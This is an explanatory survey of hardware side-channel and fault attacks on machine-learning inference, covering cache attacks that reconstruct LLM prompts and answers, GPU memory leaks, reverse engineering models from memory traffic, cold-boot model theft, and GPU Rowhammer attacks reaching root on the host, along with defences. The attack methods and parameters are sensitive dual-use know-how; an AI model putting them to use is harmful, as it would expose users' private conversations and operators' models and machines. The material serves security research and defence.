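Suppose each row holds 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes. The row for token 1,000 starts 8,192,000 bytes into the table, and the row for token 1,001 starts 8,192 bytes later. A cache line typically holds 64 bytes, so different tokens bring different lines into the cache. The model also looks up each token it generates, as input for its next step, so the lookups leak the answer as well as the prompt.

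An attacker can detect these lookups with Flush+Reload, the cache attack that requires shared memory. A spy program on a personal computer can often share memory with the victim because much of the software for running models locally, including the popular open-source program llama.cpp, maps the model file into memory instead of making its own copy. If the spy program maps the same file, the operating system gives both programs the same physical copy. The spy program needs permission to read the model file, but not access to the victim's private memory.

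### Random keys and common words

Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, attacked llama.cpp on a machine with an Intel Comet Lake processor and an NVIDIA 2070S graphics card. The model ran on the GPU, while the attack ran as an ordinary CPU program with no access to the GPU.

The main difficulty was that a running language model quickly pushes older data out of the cache. The spy program checks its chosen rows one after another, so with a longer list it takes longer to return to each row, and by then the evidence may be gone. The best compromise was to monitor about 200 tokens, although the attacked models have vocabularies of up to 128,000.

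The attack works well for API keys, the passwords that programs use to access online services. Users sometimes paste one into a prompt when they ask a model to write code. The keys in the experiment were random strings of 32 hexadecimal digits, which the model splits into short tokens from a fairly small set. The 250 most common tokens cover 86.3% of an average key. The attack recovered 80% to 90% of a key from a single answer. To recover the rest, the attacker had to monitor different tokens each time the key appeared again.

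| Tokens monitored at once | Interactions to recover 50% of the key | 80% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7 | 66 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 33 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 400 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

A partial key can still be dangerous. An attacker who knows which five of its 32 hexadecimal digits are missing has only 16⁵, or about a million, possibilities to try.

For English prose, Adiletta and Sunar monitored the most common words in film dialogue while Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from Quora. They recovered up to 40% of the tokens in one answer. The attack reveals less than this figure suggests, because the most common words are ones like "the", "and" and "to". Most of the names and technical terms that would reveal the subject are too rare to be on the list.

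### Reconstructing the conversation

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, monitored the whole vocabulary. Their spy program ran without special privileges on a computer with an Intel Core i9-13900K processor and an NVIDIA RTX 3060 graphics card, and never sent the model a prompt. They tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. On average, the reconstructed answers were 94.8% similar to the originals and the reconstructed prompts 82.7%, based on how many characters would have to change to make them match.

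Recent Intel processors fetch data they predict a program will need. This prefetching caused over 5 million false cache hits per second, which made the measurements useless until Gao and colleagues found a way around it. The remaining false hits insert random tokens into the recovered text, and missed hits leave gaps. A model generates tokens at a nearly constant rate, about 100 per second in one test, so a hit at an odd moment is probably false, while a pause twice the normal length suggests a missing token. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to correct both errors using the timing and the surrounding words. Without it, the similarity of the recovered answers to the originals fell by about 10 percentage points.

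Prompts are harder to recover than answers because the software looks up all their tokens almost at once, so the attacker learns which tokens were in the prompt but not their order. Twelve different tokens can be arranged in 479 million ways, and for 180 tokens the number of arrangements has 330 digits. The attack therefore used a second language model to find a plausible order, guided by the reconstructed answer. The reconstructed prompts were 80% to 91% similar to the originals for short questions of about 12 tokens, but only 32% to 34% similar for prompts of 180 tokens or more.

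Gao and colleagues also report that 99.9% of the reconstructed prompts were close enough in meaning to expose private content, using a threshold based on a survey of 100 people. But one can often guess a prompt from its answer. In a separate test, a model given the reconstructed answer but no cache data from the prompt met this threshold 95.8% of the time. The prompt's cache data helped far more with the exact wording, raising the similarity from 55.2% to 76.2%.

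### Where the lookup runs

A program on the CPU can't use these techniques to observe the caches of a separate graphics card, so a model running on a GPU leaks this way only if the software looks up the embeddings on the CPU. Gao and colleagues tested ten programs for running language models, and all ten leaked when the model ran on the CPU. Nine also leaked when it ran on the GPU, because by default they leave the embedding lookup to the CPU. The exception, HuggingFace Transformers, does the lookup on the GPU.

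Adiletta and Sunar suspected a different cause, NVIDIA's unified memory, which keeps copies of the same data consistent between the CPU and GPU. But they used llama.cpp, one of the nine programs that leaked in the other experiment, so the lookup may have run on the CPU.

The attacker also needs to run a program on the victim's machine. Outsiders normally can't do this on the servers behind a large commercial chatbot, so the leak mainly affects personal computers and servers shared within an organisation. On a personal computer, malicious software can often read the user's saved chats directly. The cache attack is more useful when the operating system prevents this, for example because the software runs in a sandbox or under another user's account.

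### Turning tokens back into text

After the model chooses a token, the CPU looks up the token's ID in another table to turn it back into text. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues attacked this step in *Detokenization Leaks* (2026), so their method works even if the entire model is on the GPU. However, the spy program must run on the same physical CPU core as the victim's software at the same time, which many processors allow through simultaneous multithreading.

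The programs don't share this table in memory, so Weiss and colleagues used Prime+Probe, which reveals only the group of cache slots the victim used. The core's L1 data cache has 64 such groups, so each corresponds to an average of 500 tokens in a 32,000-token vocabulary and 2,000 in a 128,000-token vocabulary. A classifier given a single measurement picked the right token less than 1% of the time.

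The attacker first sends prompts to the same running model to learn which tokens produce which measurements. This takes about six minutes with specially designed prompts, or three hours with ordinary questions. The attacker then uses a language model to search for sensible text that fits the sequence of measurements. In laboratory tests on general conversations, between 57% and 87% of the full reconstructed answers were judged equivalent in meaning to the originals.

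Another language model judged the results leniently. It accepted one reconstruction in which fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome had become cyanobacteria and fungi. The success rate for the beginning of each answer was 30% against OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, running live with a local model, about half the rate in the comparable laboratory test. The reconstructed text also tends to read fluently even when it is wrong, so an attacker can't easily tell which parts to believe.

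### Models that skip part of the work

Mixture-of-experts models process each token with a few of their subnetworks, called experts. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, uses 6 of 64 experts in each of 26 layers, which allows about 75 million combinations per layer. An attacker who sees which experts are used can often work out the token.

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) inferred which experts a model was using on a CPU and on a GPU. An expert is too large for the CPU's cache, so on the CPU they monitored memory pages, the larger blocks in which the operating system manages memory. They moved one page of each expert out of memory, let the model generate a token, and used timing to find which pages had come back. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU, they monitored the TLB, the small cache of recent address translations. They correctly identified 99.2% of the active experts on the CPU and 94.3%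 on the GPU, which let them recover 92.8% and 82.5% of the tokens in the model's answers.

These attacks identify an expert by where its weights are in memory, whereas the timing attack on Intel's AMX unit uses how long the expert runs. Making all experts the same size would therefore not stop the memory-based attacks.

Prompts again leak less than answers. The model processes all the prompt's tokens together, so the attacker learns only how many tokens went to each expert. From these counts, Ding and colleagues identified with 99.8% accuracy which of 116 illnesses a short health record mentioned, but the records followed a fixed template. For free text, accuracy was only 56.5% with short prompts and 68.8% with long ones, even with exact counts taken directly from the model. Random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. TinyMixtral, which has only four experts per layer, leaked much less,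 and accuracy on free text was below 10%.

The attacker must also train on text similar to what they want to recover. The attack recovered 67.8% of the tokens in answers to general prompts after training only on medical questions and answers, compared with 93.6% after training on general prompts. These figures also come from expert choices recorded directly in the model. Weiss and colleagues add that the attacks depend on non-standard sharing. On the CPU, the attacker and victim must share the experts' memory pages, and the prompt attack on the GPU reads performance counters, which an administrator can restrict.

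A related leak affects ordinary models if the software skips neurons whose output is zero, because the weights it reads then depend on the text. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) exploited this in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, a confidential computing technology. The malicious host can't read the virtual machine's memory but can see which pages it uses. The host tries likely tokens on a copy of the public base model until one activates the same neurons. Monitoring 100 neurons in the first layer was enough to recover prompts and answers with a BLEU score above 0.95, where 1 means a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%.

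### Data left behind on the GPU

Each processing block in a GPU has its own scratchpad, which AMD and others call local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found in *LeftoverLocals* that GPUs from several manufacturers did not clear this memory between programs. A second program could therefore read whatever the first had left there, without having to infer it from timing.

The attacker needs only permission to run programs on the same GPU. Data can leak between users and between software containers, which cloud providers often use to separate applications. Web pages don't appear able to exploit the leak, because browsers add memory checks to the GPU programs they run.

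On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the attacker could read about 5.5 megabytes at a time, practically all of the chip's local memory (84 processing blocks with 64 kilobytes each). While llama.cpp ran a model with 7 billion parameters, the leak added up to 181 megabytes per query, or about 33 full readings.

To reconstruct the answer, Sorensen and Khlaaf targeted the model's last layer, which multiplies a short list of numbers by a large matrix of weights to score every possible next token. The list fits in local memory, so the attacker can copy all of it. The weights don't fit, but if the victim uses an open-weight model, the attacker can identify it from other leaked data and download the weights. Repeating the multiplication then gives the victim's next token. Sorensen and Khlaaf demonstrated this on a live chat and describe the reconstruction as having "relatively high fidelity".

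| Vendor | Affected? | Status on 1 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Still vulnerable; AMD was investigating mitigations |
| Apple | Yes | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips and apparently on some older devices, but not on the MacBook Air with an M2 chip |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Some GPUs | Fix released to customers in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | No, according to the companies | No fix needed |
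| Intel | No leak found on two GPUs | No response from Intel |

The vendors may have released more fixes since then, and owners of affected devices can look up the flaw's identifier, CVE-2023-4969, in current security bulletins. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that NVIDIA may have avoided the problem because earlier researchers had found similar leaks on its GPUs.

### Caches in serving software

Language-model services can also leak information through their prompt and key-value caches, which are data structures, not hardware caches. If two users' prompts begin with the same words and the service reuses the stored results, the second user gets an answer sooner. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) used these timing differences to reconstruct private prompts and system instructions in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, as described by Adiletta and Sunar. The attacker needs access to the service but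 not to the machine it runs on. The operator can stop this leak in software by not reusing one user's cached results for another.

### Clearing memory and hiding the pattern

Clearing local memory stops LeftoverLocals. A GPU program can overwrite the memory it used with zeros before it ends, but the compiler may remove this step because the program never reads the zeros. Most users also can't change the GPU programs they run, which are often deep inside software libraries. A fix from the manufacturer is therefore much more practical.

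To hide which token it is looking up, the software could read the entire embedding table every time. For 128,000 tokens and rows of 8,192 bytes, that means reading about 1 gigabyte per token instead of 8 kilobytes. Adiletta and Sunar also suggest reading random rows as decoys, but note that extra reads would slow the model down. Doing the lookup on the GPU hides it from CPU cache attacks without these extra reads, but the CPU still has to turn the output tokens back into text. The table for that step is much smaller. For example, 128,000 entries of 32 bytes each would take about 4 megabytes, so reading all of it for every token would slow the model down far less.

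Running all 64 experts in a layer of DeepSeek-V2 Lite, instead of 6, would hide which ones were chosen, but that part of the model would need almost 11 times as much computation. For software that skips inactive neurons, Jo and colleagues cite a 32% reduction in computation on one model. Giving up the skipping would mean about 47% more computation.

### Not sharing memory or cores

Flush+Reload fails if the attacker and the victim have separate copies of the model. Gao and colleagues found that turning off memory mapping in llama.cpp made loading 17% slower and increased memory use by nearly 32% when two or more copies of the model were running. The operating system must also avoid merging identical memory pages, or the two programs may share the model again. Gao and colleagues prefer access control that lets only approved programs share the model's memory, but the software for running local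 models doesn't yet offer it.

Separate copies of the model don't stop the attack by Weiss and colleagues, which doesn't need a shared copy. Turning off simultaneous multithreading stops it, because two programs can no longer use the same core at once, but this can reduce performance by 25% to 35%. Restarting the model moves the table to a new place in memory, which makes the attacker's training data useless. But the attacker can collect new data in about six minutes with specially designed prompts.

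## What can be learned from DRAM and the traffic to it?

Anyone who can read a machine's DRAM while a model is running can copy the whole model, because all its weights are stored there. Encrypting the memory stops simple copying, but the accelerator still has to request data from it, and the pattern of these requests can reveal the model's architecture and sometimes information about its weights.

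### What encryption leaves visible

Memory encryption scrambles data before it leaves the chip. The memory still needs a readable row address and a read or write command, so addresses and commands normally cross the circuit board unencrypted. An attacker who probes the wires on the board can see the address, type and time of each request. Encryption doesn't hide the amount of data either, since 9,408 bytes of weights are still about 9,408 bytes after encryption.

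On a CPU, the caches serve many memory requests before they reach DRAM. Dedicated accelerators often fetch their data directly from DRAM and in a fixed order, which makes the list of requests much easier to interpret.

Encrypted data can also leak information. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used such leaks to recover weights from networks in protected environments.

### Where one layer ends and the next begins

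*Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Hua, Zhang and Suh, 2018) showed how to reconstruct a network from this list. The attacker can send inputs to the accelerator and observe its memory traffic, but can't decrypt the data.

The accelerator reads the weights but never changes them during inference, so an address that it only reads probably holds weights. An address that it writes to holds a layer's output. When the accelerator starts reading an output it has just written, the next layer has begun. A shortcut connection is also visible, because the accelerator reads an output from several layers earlier.

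Liu and colleagues explain that each set of weights or outputs occupies one continuous stretch of memory, so an attacker can work out its size from the range of addresses. The attacker should count each address only once, because a chip with little on-chip memory may read the same weights several times.

### From bytes to the shape of a layer

Suppose an accelerator receives a colour image of 224×224 pixels and writes 802,816 bytes before it starts reading them back. At 8 bits per value, the output could be 16 channels of 224×224 values, 64 channels of 112×112 or 256 channels of 56×56.

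The weights narrow the choice. Each output channel comes from one filter, so for a square kernel of width k,

k² = number of weights / (input channels × filters)

A colour image has three input channels. If the accelerator read 9,408 bytes of weights, also at 8 bits each, the three options are:

| Output | Filters | k² | Kernel | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224×16 | 16 | 196 | 14×14 | 472 million |
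| 112×112×64 | 64 | 49 | 7×7 | 118 million |
| 56×56×256 | 256 | 12.25 | Impossible | |

The last option is impossible because it would need a kernel 3.5 pixels wide. The first needs four times as many multiplications as the second, and a layer's running time is roughly proportional to the number of multiplications. The attacker can therefore compare the layer's time with that of other layers and settle on the second option, 112×112×64 with a 7×7 kernel, which is the first layer of ResNet-50.

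Sometimes the measurements fit more than one design. The second layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 256 filters of 5×5, followed by pooling. A layer with 64 filters of 10×10 and no pooling would have the same number of weights (614,400) and write the same number of outputs (43,264). The number of multiplications differs by only 8%, and Hua and colleagues couldn't rule out either version.

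The attack left 24 possible structures for AlexNet. After training, their accuracies ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%, so an attacker could pick a good one without knowing which the victim used. For SqueezeNet, a more modern classifier built from repeated modules, assuming that all the modules were identical reduced the candidates to nine. A few rounds of training were enough to identify the unpromising ones.

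### How far the reconstruction carries over

Mohammadi and colleagues still use the attack by Hua and colleagues as their example of a memory leak in their 2026 survey. However, Batina and colleagues point out that the measurements came from a hardware Trojan added for the experiment, so the attack was not tested on a commercial product.

*Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) extends the method to two common accelerator designs. A weight-stationary accelerator keeps each weight in place while the inputs move past it, and an output-stationary one keeps each running total in place. They reload data in different orders, which gives the attacker further clues. The method fully recovered several well-known image networks.

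A model's architecture is harder to infer from memory traffic on a GPU. One layer can run as more than ten separate GPU programs, and the caches absorb part of the traffic. The attacker also may not know how the addresses on the bus relate to the program's addresses. DeepSniffer, an attack on GPUs, therefore predicts the architecture from statistical patterns, such as the amount of data read and written.

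These attacks all targeted image classifiers. In principle, a probe could reveal more about a language model. If the software reads a token's row of the embedding table from DRAM, the address identifies the token even when the contents are encrypted.

### Weights that leak through skipped zeros

In an ordinary network, the addresses reveal how many weights there are but not their values. However, if the accelerator compresses its outputs by storing only the nonzero numbers, the amount of data it writes depends on the results of the computation, so the traffic can reveal the values too.

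Hua and colleagues used this to learn about the weights. In a simplified case, the attacker submits an image that is black except for one pixel with the value x. After ReLU, the output is

y = max(0, w × x + b)

where w is the weight for that pixel and b is the filter's bias, a constant added to every result. If b is −0.5 and w is 0.25, the output is zero until x exceeds 2. The attacker makes the pixel gradually brighter and notices that the accelerator writes one more number once x passes 2. At that point w × 2 + b = 0, so w must be −b/2. Repeating this for the other pixels gives every weight as a multiple of the same unknown bias.

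This attack needs precise control over the inputs and an accelerator that compresses its outputs in this way. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (2019) likewise states that access patterns generally reveal the architecture, but reveal the rest of the model only if the hardware uses such data-dependent optimizations.

### Pruned networks

Pruning removes weights that contribute little to a model's accuracy. If a layer has 73,728 weights and the developer removes 80% of them, the bus carries only about 14,700 weights and their positions. The formula for the kernel size no longer works, because the attacker doesn't know how many weights the layer originally had. According to *SparseLock* (2023), earlier attacks fail on pruned and compressed networks for this reason, but a newer attack, HuffDuff, works on both.

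*NeuroPlug* (2024) explains that HuffDuff combines timing with an effect at the edges of the image. When a filter is centred on an edge pixel, part of it hangs over the border and has nothing to multiply. A 3×3 filter centred on a corner pixel covers four pixels instead of nine. The affected strip is one pixel wide for a 3×3 filter and two for a 5×5 filter, so an attacker who can tell where the strip ends learns the filter's size, even if most of its weights are missing.

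### Bandwidth alone

Some proposed memory systems encrypt the addresses as well, so an observer can see only how much data crosses the bus at each moment. In *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021), Banerjee, Wei and colleagues found that this was still enough to learn about a network's layers.

A large layer's weights don't fit on the chip, so the accelerator loads them in pieces called tiles. The compiler chooses the tile size that makes each layer run fastest. Loading each tile produces a burst of DRAM traffic, and the size, number and spacing of the bursts depend on the layer's shape.

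Banerjee and colleagues tested six image classifiers on VTA, an open accelerator design, running on an FPGA at 100 megahertz. They added a counter that recorded how much data the accelerator read, and checked it 250,000 times a second, or once every 400 clock cycles. They then trained separate classifiers to find the boundaries between layers and to identify each layer from a list of known types.

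The attack found 73.9% of the layer boundaries overall. On ResNet-50, about two thirds of the boundaries it reported were false, partly because some of the network's layers are very short. Given the correct boundaries, it identified 95.3% of the layers, compared with about 83% from running time alone. A real attacker would have to find the boundaries first, so the accuracy of the whole attack would be lower than 95.3%.

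The experiment represents a malicious host that can read traffic counters. Banerjee and colleagues argue that a co-tenant without special rights could measure the same pattern by noticing when its own memory requests slow down, but they did not test this. Such an attack would matter a great deal for cloud services because it wouldn't require a probe or access to the counters.

### Reading the model from memory

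If the memory isn't encrypted, an attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the architecture. All of an ordinary model's weights have to reach the chip during a single inference, so recording the bus for that long captures a full copy. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) considers this threat for edge accelerators, where an attacker can attach a probe to the GDDR bus.

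A cold-boot attack reads the data left in DRAM after the power goes off, without a probe on the bus. DRAM cells lose their charge gradually, and more slowly when they are cold. If the attacker cools the memory and quickly restarts the machine with their own software, most of the data is still there.

Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *DeepFreeze*, used this to steal models from a setup with Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2. The accelerator itself was not the target. It depends on a host computer, in this case a Raspberry Pi, which decrypts the model in its own main memory before sending it to the accelerator. Encrypting the model file and the storage card therefore didn't help. (*DeepFreeze* calls this memory SRAM, but a Raspberry Pi's main memory is DRAM.)

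The attacker needed physical access to a device with the model loaded and had to be able to start the Pi from a different storage card. When the Pi restarted, it cleared its L2 cache but not its main memory. The equipment cost less than $10.

More of the data survived at lower temperatures, with 99.96% intact at −30 °C, 99% at −20 °C and only 62% at −10 °C. Repeating the attack didn't help much, because the errors tended to affect the same bits each time.

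### Repairing the stolen copy

Won and colleagues first had to find the model among the other data in memory, which they could do because Intel's format is public. The format stores the architecture as structured text and the weights as one long series of numbers. They repaired errors in the text with a syntax checker and a dictionary, and recovered the architecture every time.

Errors in the weights were harder to detect. The weights of trained networks mostly lie between −5 and 5, so Won and colleagues treated any weight outside this range as damaged and halved it until it fell within the range. For example, flipping the leading exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which repeated halving reduces to 4. The repaired weight is still wrong, but it no longer ruins the entire computation.

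About 0.04% of the weights still had errors. On six small networks trained on CIFAR-10, the copies lost at most 0.5% of the original accuracy. In one test, 97.66% of adversarial examples worked on both the copy and the original, so an attacker could use the stolen copy to prepare attacks on the original.

Less careful cooling would cause more errors. When Won and colleagues changed 1% of the 1s to 0s and 0.1% of the 0s to 1s, the copies lost up to 70% of their accuracy. The researchers repaired much of this damage with knowledge distillation, which trains the damaged copy to imitate the original model's answers. With 10,000 images from a different dataset, the final accuracy loss was between 3% and 8%. For this step, the attacker needs the victim's device to keep working, because it provides the original model's answers.

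Intel recommended secure hardware enclaves in response, but cheap host computers often lack them. Clearing the memory at every start would be simpler, although Won and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker with access to the hardware could disable this step.

### Inferring weights from bit flips

Rowhammer can also reveal data. Whether a vulnerable bit flips depends partly on the bits stored next to it. If an attacker's data lies beside the victim's in DRAM, the attacker can check which of their own bits have flipped and infer the victim's bits without reading them.

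In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) used this to recover parts of a model's weights. They concentrated on the most significant bit of each weight because knowing it narrows the range of possible values the most. In an 8-bit signed number, for instance, this bit shows whether the number is negative, which halves the range.

The attack recovered about 90% of these leading bits, or roughly 11.5% of all the model's bits. Rakin and colleagues then trained a substitute model with the same architecture, keeping its weights close to the ranges that the known bits allowed.

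| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Victim's model | 93% |
| Copy with the stolen bits | 88.65% to 89.42% |
| Copy with only the architecture | 72.6% |

The stolen bits therefore closed about four fifths of the gap between the victim's model and a copy that used only the architecture. (The abstract gives an accuracy of more than 90%, which is slightly higher than these detailed results.)

Collecting the bits took 10.4 days, but a deployed model's weights often stay the same for much longer. The victim's model ran on a CPU with DDR3, an older generation of memory, so the result doesn't show that the method works on a GPU. *DeepSteal* does show that partial access to the weights can be valuable, so a defence that protects most of a model's bits may still fail if it leaves the leading ones exposed.

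### Memory inside the package

HBM has no exposed wires to probe, as Lee and colleagues note, and an attacker can't move it to another machine. This blocks the simplest ways to record addresses or copy weights from the bus.

HBM doesn't block every attack described here. A malicious host can still read traffic counters, and a co-tenant could still notice delays, because both measure the traffic from inside the machine. Cold-boot attacks don't always require removing the memory. Won and colleagues left the Pi's memory in place and exploited the way the device started up. They mention memory stacked inside a package as a case where this approach could be used, but they didn't test it on HBM.

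The host's memory is usually separate DRAM, even when the accelerator uses HBM. If the model passes through the host's memory unencrypted, an attacker can copy it from there without attacking the accelerator's memory.

### Hiding the addresses

Oblivious RAM, or ORAM, hides which data a program accesses by moving the data around and making extra requests. Path ORAM, a well-known version, spreads the data over a binary tree. For every request, the chip reads all the blocks on one path through the tree and writes them back in a new arrangement, and an observer sees only a random path.

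The overhead is very high for a large model. A 2-gigabyte model, with one billion 16-bit weights, has about 31 million blocks of 64 bytes. For each block it needs, the chip reads and writes four blocks at each of roughly 25 levels, or about 100 blocks in total. Generating one token would take around 200 gigabytes of reads and as many of writes, instead of 2 gigabytes of reads. Larger blocks and keeping the top of the tree on the chip would lower these figures, but the overhead would still be severe.

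ORAM also hides only the addresses. A layer with twice as many weights still needs twice as many requests, so the bandwidth attack could still work.

Liu and colleagues describe a combination of measures designed for neural networks that needs far fewer extra requests than ORAM. The accelerator shuffles each layer's data before using it, adds dummy requests and places the data at random addresses. An observer can see which part of memory is in use, but not which requests are real or the order in which the computation needs the data. This greatly increases the number of architectures that could fit the observed traffic. It doesn't hide the traffic completely, so an attacker with other clues may still be able to narrow the choice.

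### Keeping the traffic constant

Traffic shaping hides the amount and timing of requests. Banerjee and colleagues changed their accelerator to send requests of equal size at equal intervals. It split larger requests and sent fake requests whenever it had nothing to fetch.

At a fixed 200 megabytes per second, this made the models 14.6% slower on average and 19.3% slower in the worst case. Less than 0.01% of the layer boundaries that the attacker then reported were real, which made the rest of the attack useless. A higher rate would slow the models less but waste more bandwidth on fake requests, which also use energy and can interfere with other users.

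Using the same tile size for every layer would need no new hardware, but it is a weaker option. Banerjee and colleagues compared 800 tile settings for each model. A typical setting took about 1.2 times as long as the best one, and some took up to twice as long. The number of tiles would still vary from layer to layer, so an attacker might recognise larger layers by how long they run.

Constant traffic doesn't hide the total running time, which still gives a rough idea of the model's size. To hide that, the accelerator would have to keep sending requests after the model has finished, or delay every answer until a fixed time. Constant traffic also has to be combined with encrypted or randomised addresses, because an observer who can read the addresses could still find the layers as Hua and colleagues did.

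## How can Rowhammer flip bits in GPU memory, and how far does that reach?

Rowhammer lets a program change data that it has no permission to write. Researchers demonstrated it on CPU memory more than a decade ago, but on a separate graphics card only in 2025. Across five attacks on NVIDIA cards since then, the number of flipped bits has grown from eight to tens of thousands, and the damage has grown from spoiling a model's accuracy to taking over the computer that hosts the card. All five work on cards with GDDR6 memory.

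### How hammering drains a cell

When the memory controller activates a row of DRAM, the voltage on that row's wire rises and falls, and cells in the adjacent rows leak slightly more charge than usual. One activation makes no practical difference, but after thousands, a weak cell can lose so much charge that it reads as the opposite value. The next refresh then makes the error permanent by writing the flipped value back to the cell.

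The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of activations that flips a bit. It has fallen as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues cite thresholds of 139,000 activations for DDR3, 10,000 for the newer DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4. They measured 12,300 for the GDDR6 memory on an RTX A6000.

Bit flips also depend on the stored data. Most of the weak cells that Lin and colleagues found flipped only from 0 to 1 and a few only from 1 to 0, and the values stored around a cell affected how often it flipped. *DeepSteal* used this dependence to infer a model's weights on a CPU. Lin and colleagues suggest that the same could work on a GPU, but they did not test this.

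Target Row Refresh (TRR) is the memory manufacturers' main defence. Circuitry inside the DRAM chip keeps a short list of recently active rows and gives their neighbours an extra refresh before those neighbours lose too much charge. Manufacturers keep the details secret, but the list is limited in size. Attackers therefore also access decoy rows in the same bank, which push the rows they want to hammer off the list. Lin and colleagues found that the list on the A6000 holds 16 rows per bank.

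### Why GPUs had seemed safe

With about 22 milliseconds between refreshes of the same row and at least 45 nanoseconds between activations in a bank, the upper limit on the A6000 is

22 ms / 45 ns ≈ 490,000 activations

A program that waits for each read to finish before starting the next gets nowhere near this limit. A read from GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, several times as long as on a CPU, because requests have to cross a very large chip:

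22 ms / 300 ns ≈ 73,000 activations

That is six times the threshold, so it would be more than enough without TRR. But an attacker who has to spread the reads evenly over at least 17 rows gets only about 4,300 activations per row, roughly a third of what is needed.

GPUs make up for slow reads by running many threads at once. Lin and colleagues used this to keep the memory controller busy, with some requests activating rows while others were still crossing the chip. Their attack made about 393,000 activations per refresh period, timed to fit between refresh commands. That was about 16,400 for each of 24 rows, enough to flip the weakest cells.

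### Eight flips on one card

The *GPUHammer* campaign took 30 hours for each of four memory banks on the A6000 and found eight weak bits, with at least one in every bank. The same campaign found none on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM2e memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6. All these tests ran with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off.

An ordinary co-tenant on a time-sliced GPU can use such flips to damage another user's model, because the victim's data stay in memory during the attacker's turn. A typical turn lasts 250 milliseconds, or about 11 refresh periods.

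The attacker also has to get the victim's weights into vulnerable memory. In the experiment, the attacker looked for weak bits in its own memory, then freed a piece that contained one so that the victim's software would reuse that piece. This relied on RAPIDS Memory Manager, which NVIDIA recommends and which reuses freed memory immediately. NVIDIA's standard allocator takes longer to reuse freed memory, and Lin and colleagues left attacks on it to future work.

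They tried four of the eight flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips hit a weight's leading exponent bit, which can make the weight enormous, and accuracy fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% or less. The other two changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each with a different weight stored at the memory bit that flips, but eight attempts were usually enough. With 32-bit weights, none of the flips could reach the leading exponent bit.

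*GPUHammer* therefore proved that an ordinary user could corrupt another user's model, but the attacker had little choice about what to change.

### Corrupting the GPU's page tables

Three attacks published in 2026 targeted the GPU's page tables. The driver sets up these tables, with one entry for each page of memory, and the hardware uses them to translate a program's virtual addresses into physical locations. A program normally can't read another program's data because its own tables contain no entry that points to it.

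On NVIDIA GPUs, these tables are stored in the same DRAM as the users' data. Suppose page numbers count memory in steps of 4 kilobytes, and an entry contains the number 1,000. If Rowhammer flips the bit worth 4,096, the entry changes to 5,096 and points to a location 16 megabytes away. The program still uses the same virtual address, but now reads and writes somebody else's page.

A single wrong page is of limited use unless it contains another of the attacker's page tables. The attacker can then edit that table like ordinary data and make its entries point anywhere in GPU memory.

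*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can get page tables placed among user data on an A6000 with ECC off. The driver normally keeps page tables away from user data, but puts new tables among the data once the original space is full. An attacker who controls which memory is free can influence where a new table goes, and can tell from a delay in memory access when the driver has created one.

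A 21-hour search of six banks found 34 weak bits. Nine were positioned where a flip could redirect a page-table entry far enough to be useful. After this preparation, the attack took an average of 17 seconds.

With access to all of the GPU's memory, the attacker could copy the weights of a running language model. Lin and colleagues also stole encryption keys from a program that used NVIDIA's cryptography library. The keys stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, but the attack recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

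Another experiment altered a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication, instead of the victim's weights. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking the weights would not reveal this attack, because they are still correct.

### From the graphics card to the host

A GPU can also read and write the host computer's memory directly, so the CPU doesn't have to copy every piece of data. Each page-table entry has a field that specifies whether the page is in GPU or host memory. An attacker who can rewrite the entries can therefore use the GPU to read and write host memory, unless something else blocks the access.

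The IOMMU is meant to limit the GPU to approved parts of the host's memory. If it is off, a corrupted page table can give the attacker access to all of that memory, including the operating system's data. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, and Wan, Guo and colleagues, in *GeForge*, both took over the host this way. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, so it is not unusual for a machine to lack this protection.

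*GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* also found more weak bits than *GPUHammer*. *GDDRHammer* hammered the rows on both sides of its target and flipped about 95 bits per bank on an A6000, compared with two in *GPUHammer*. Tom's Hardware reports that *GeForge* produced 202 bit flips on an A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

*GPUBreach* works even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some host memory, because the GPU and its driver exchange messages there. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from these messages without checking them. By changing the stated length of a message, the attacker could make the driver write past the end of a buffer and overwrite data in the operating system's kernel. This gave the attacker a root shell, and with it full control of the machine.

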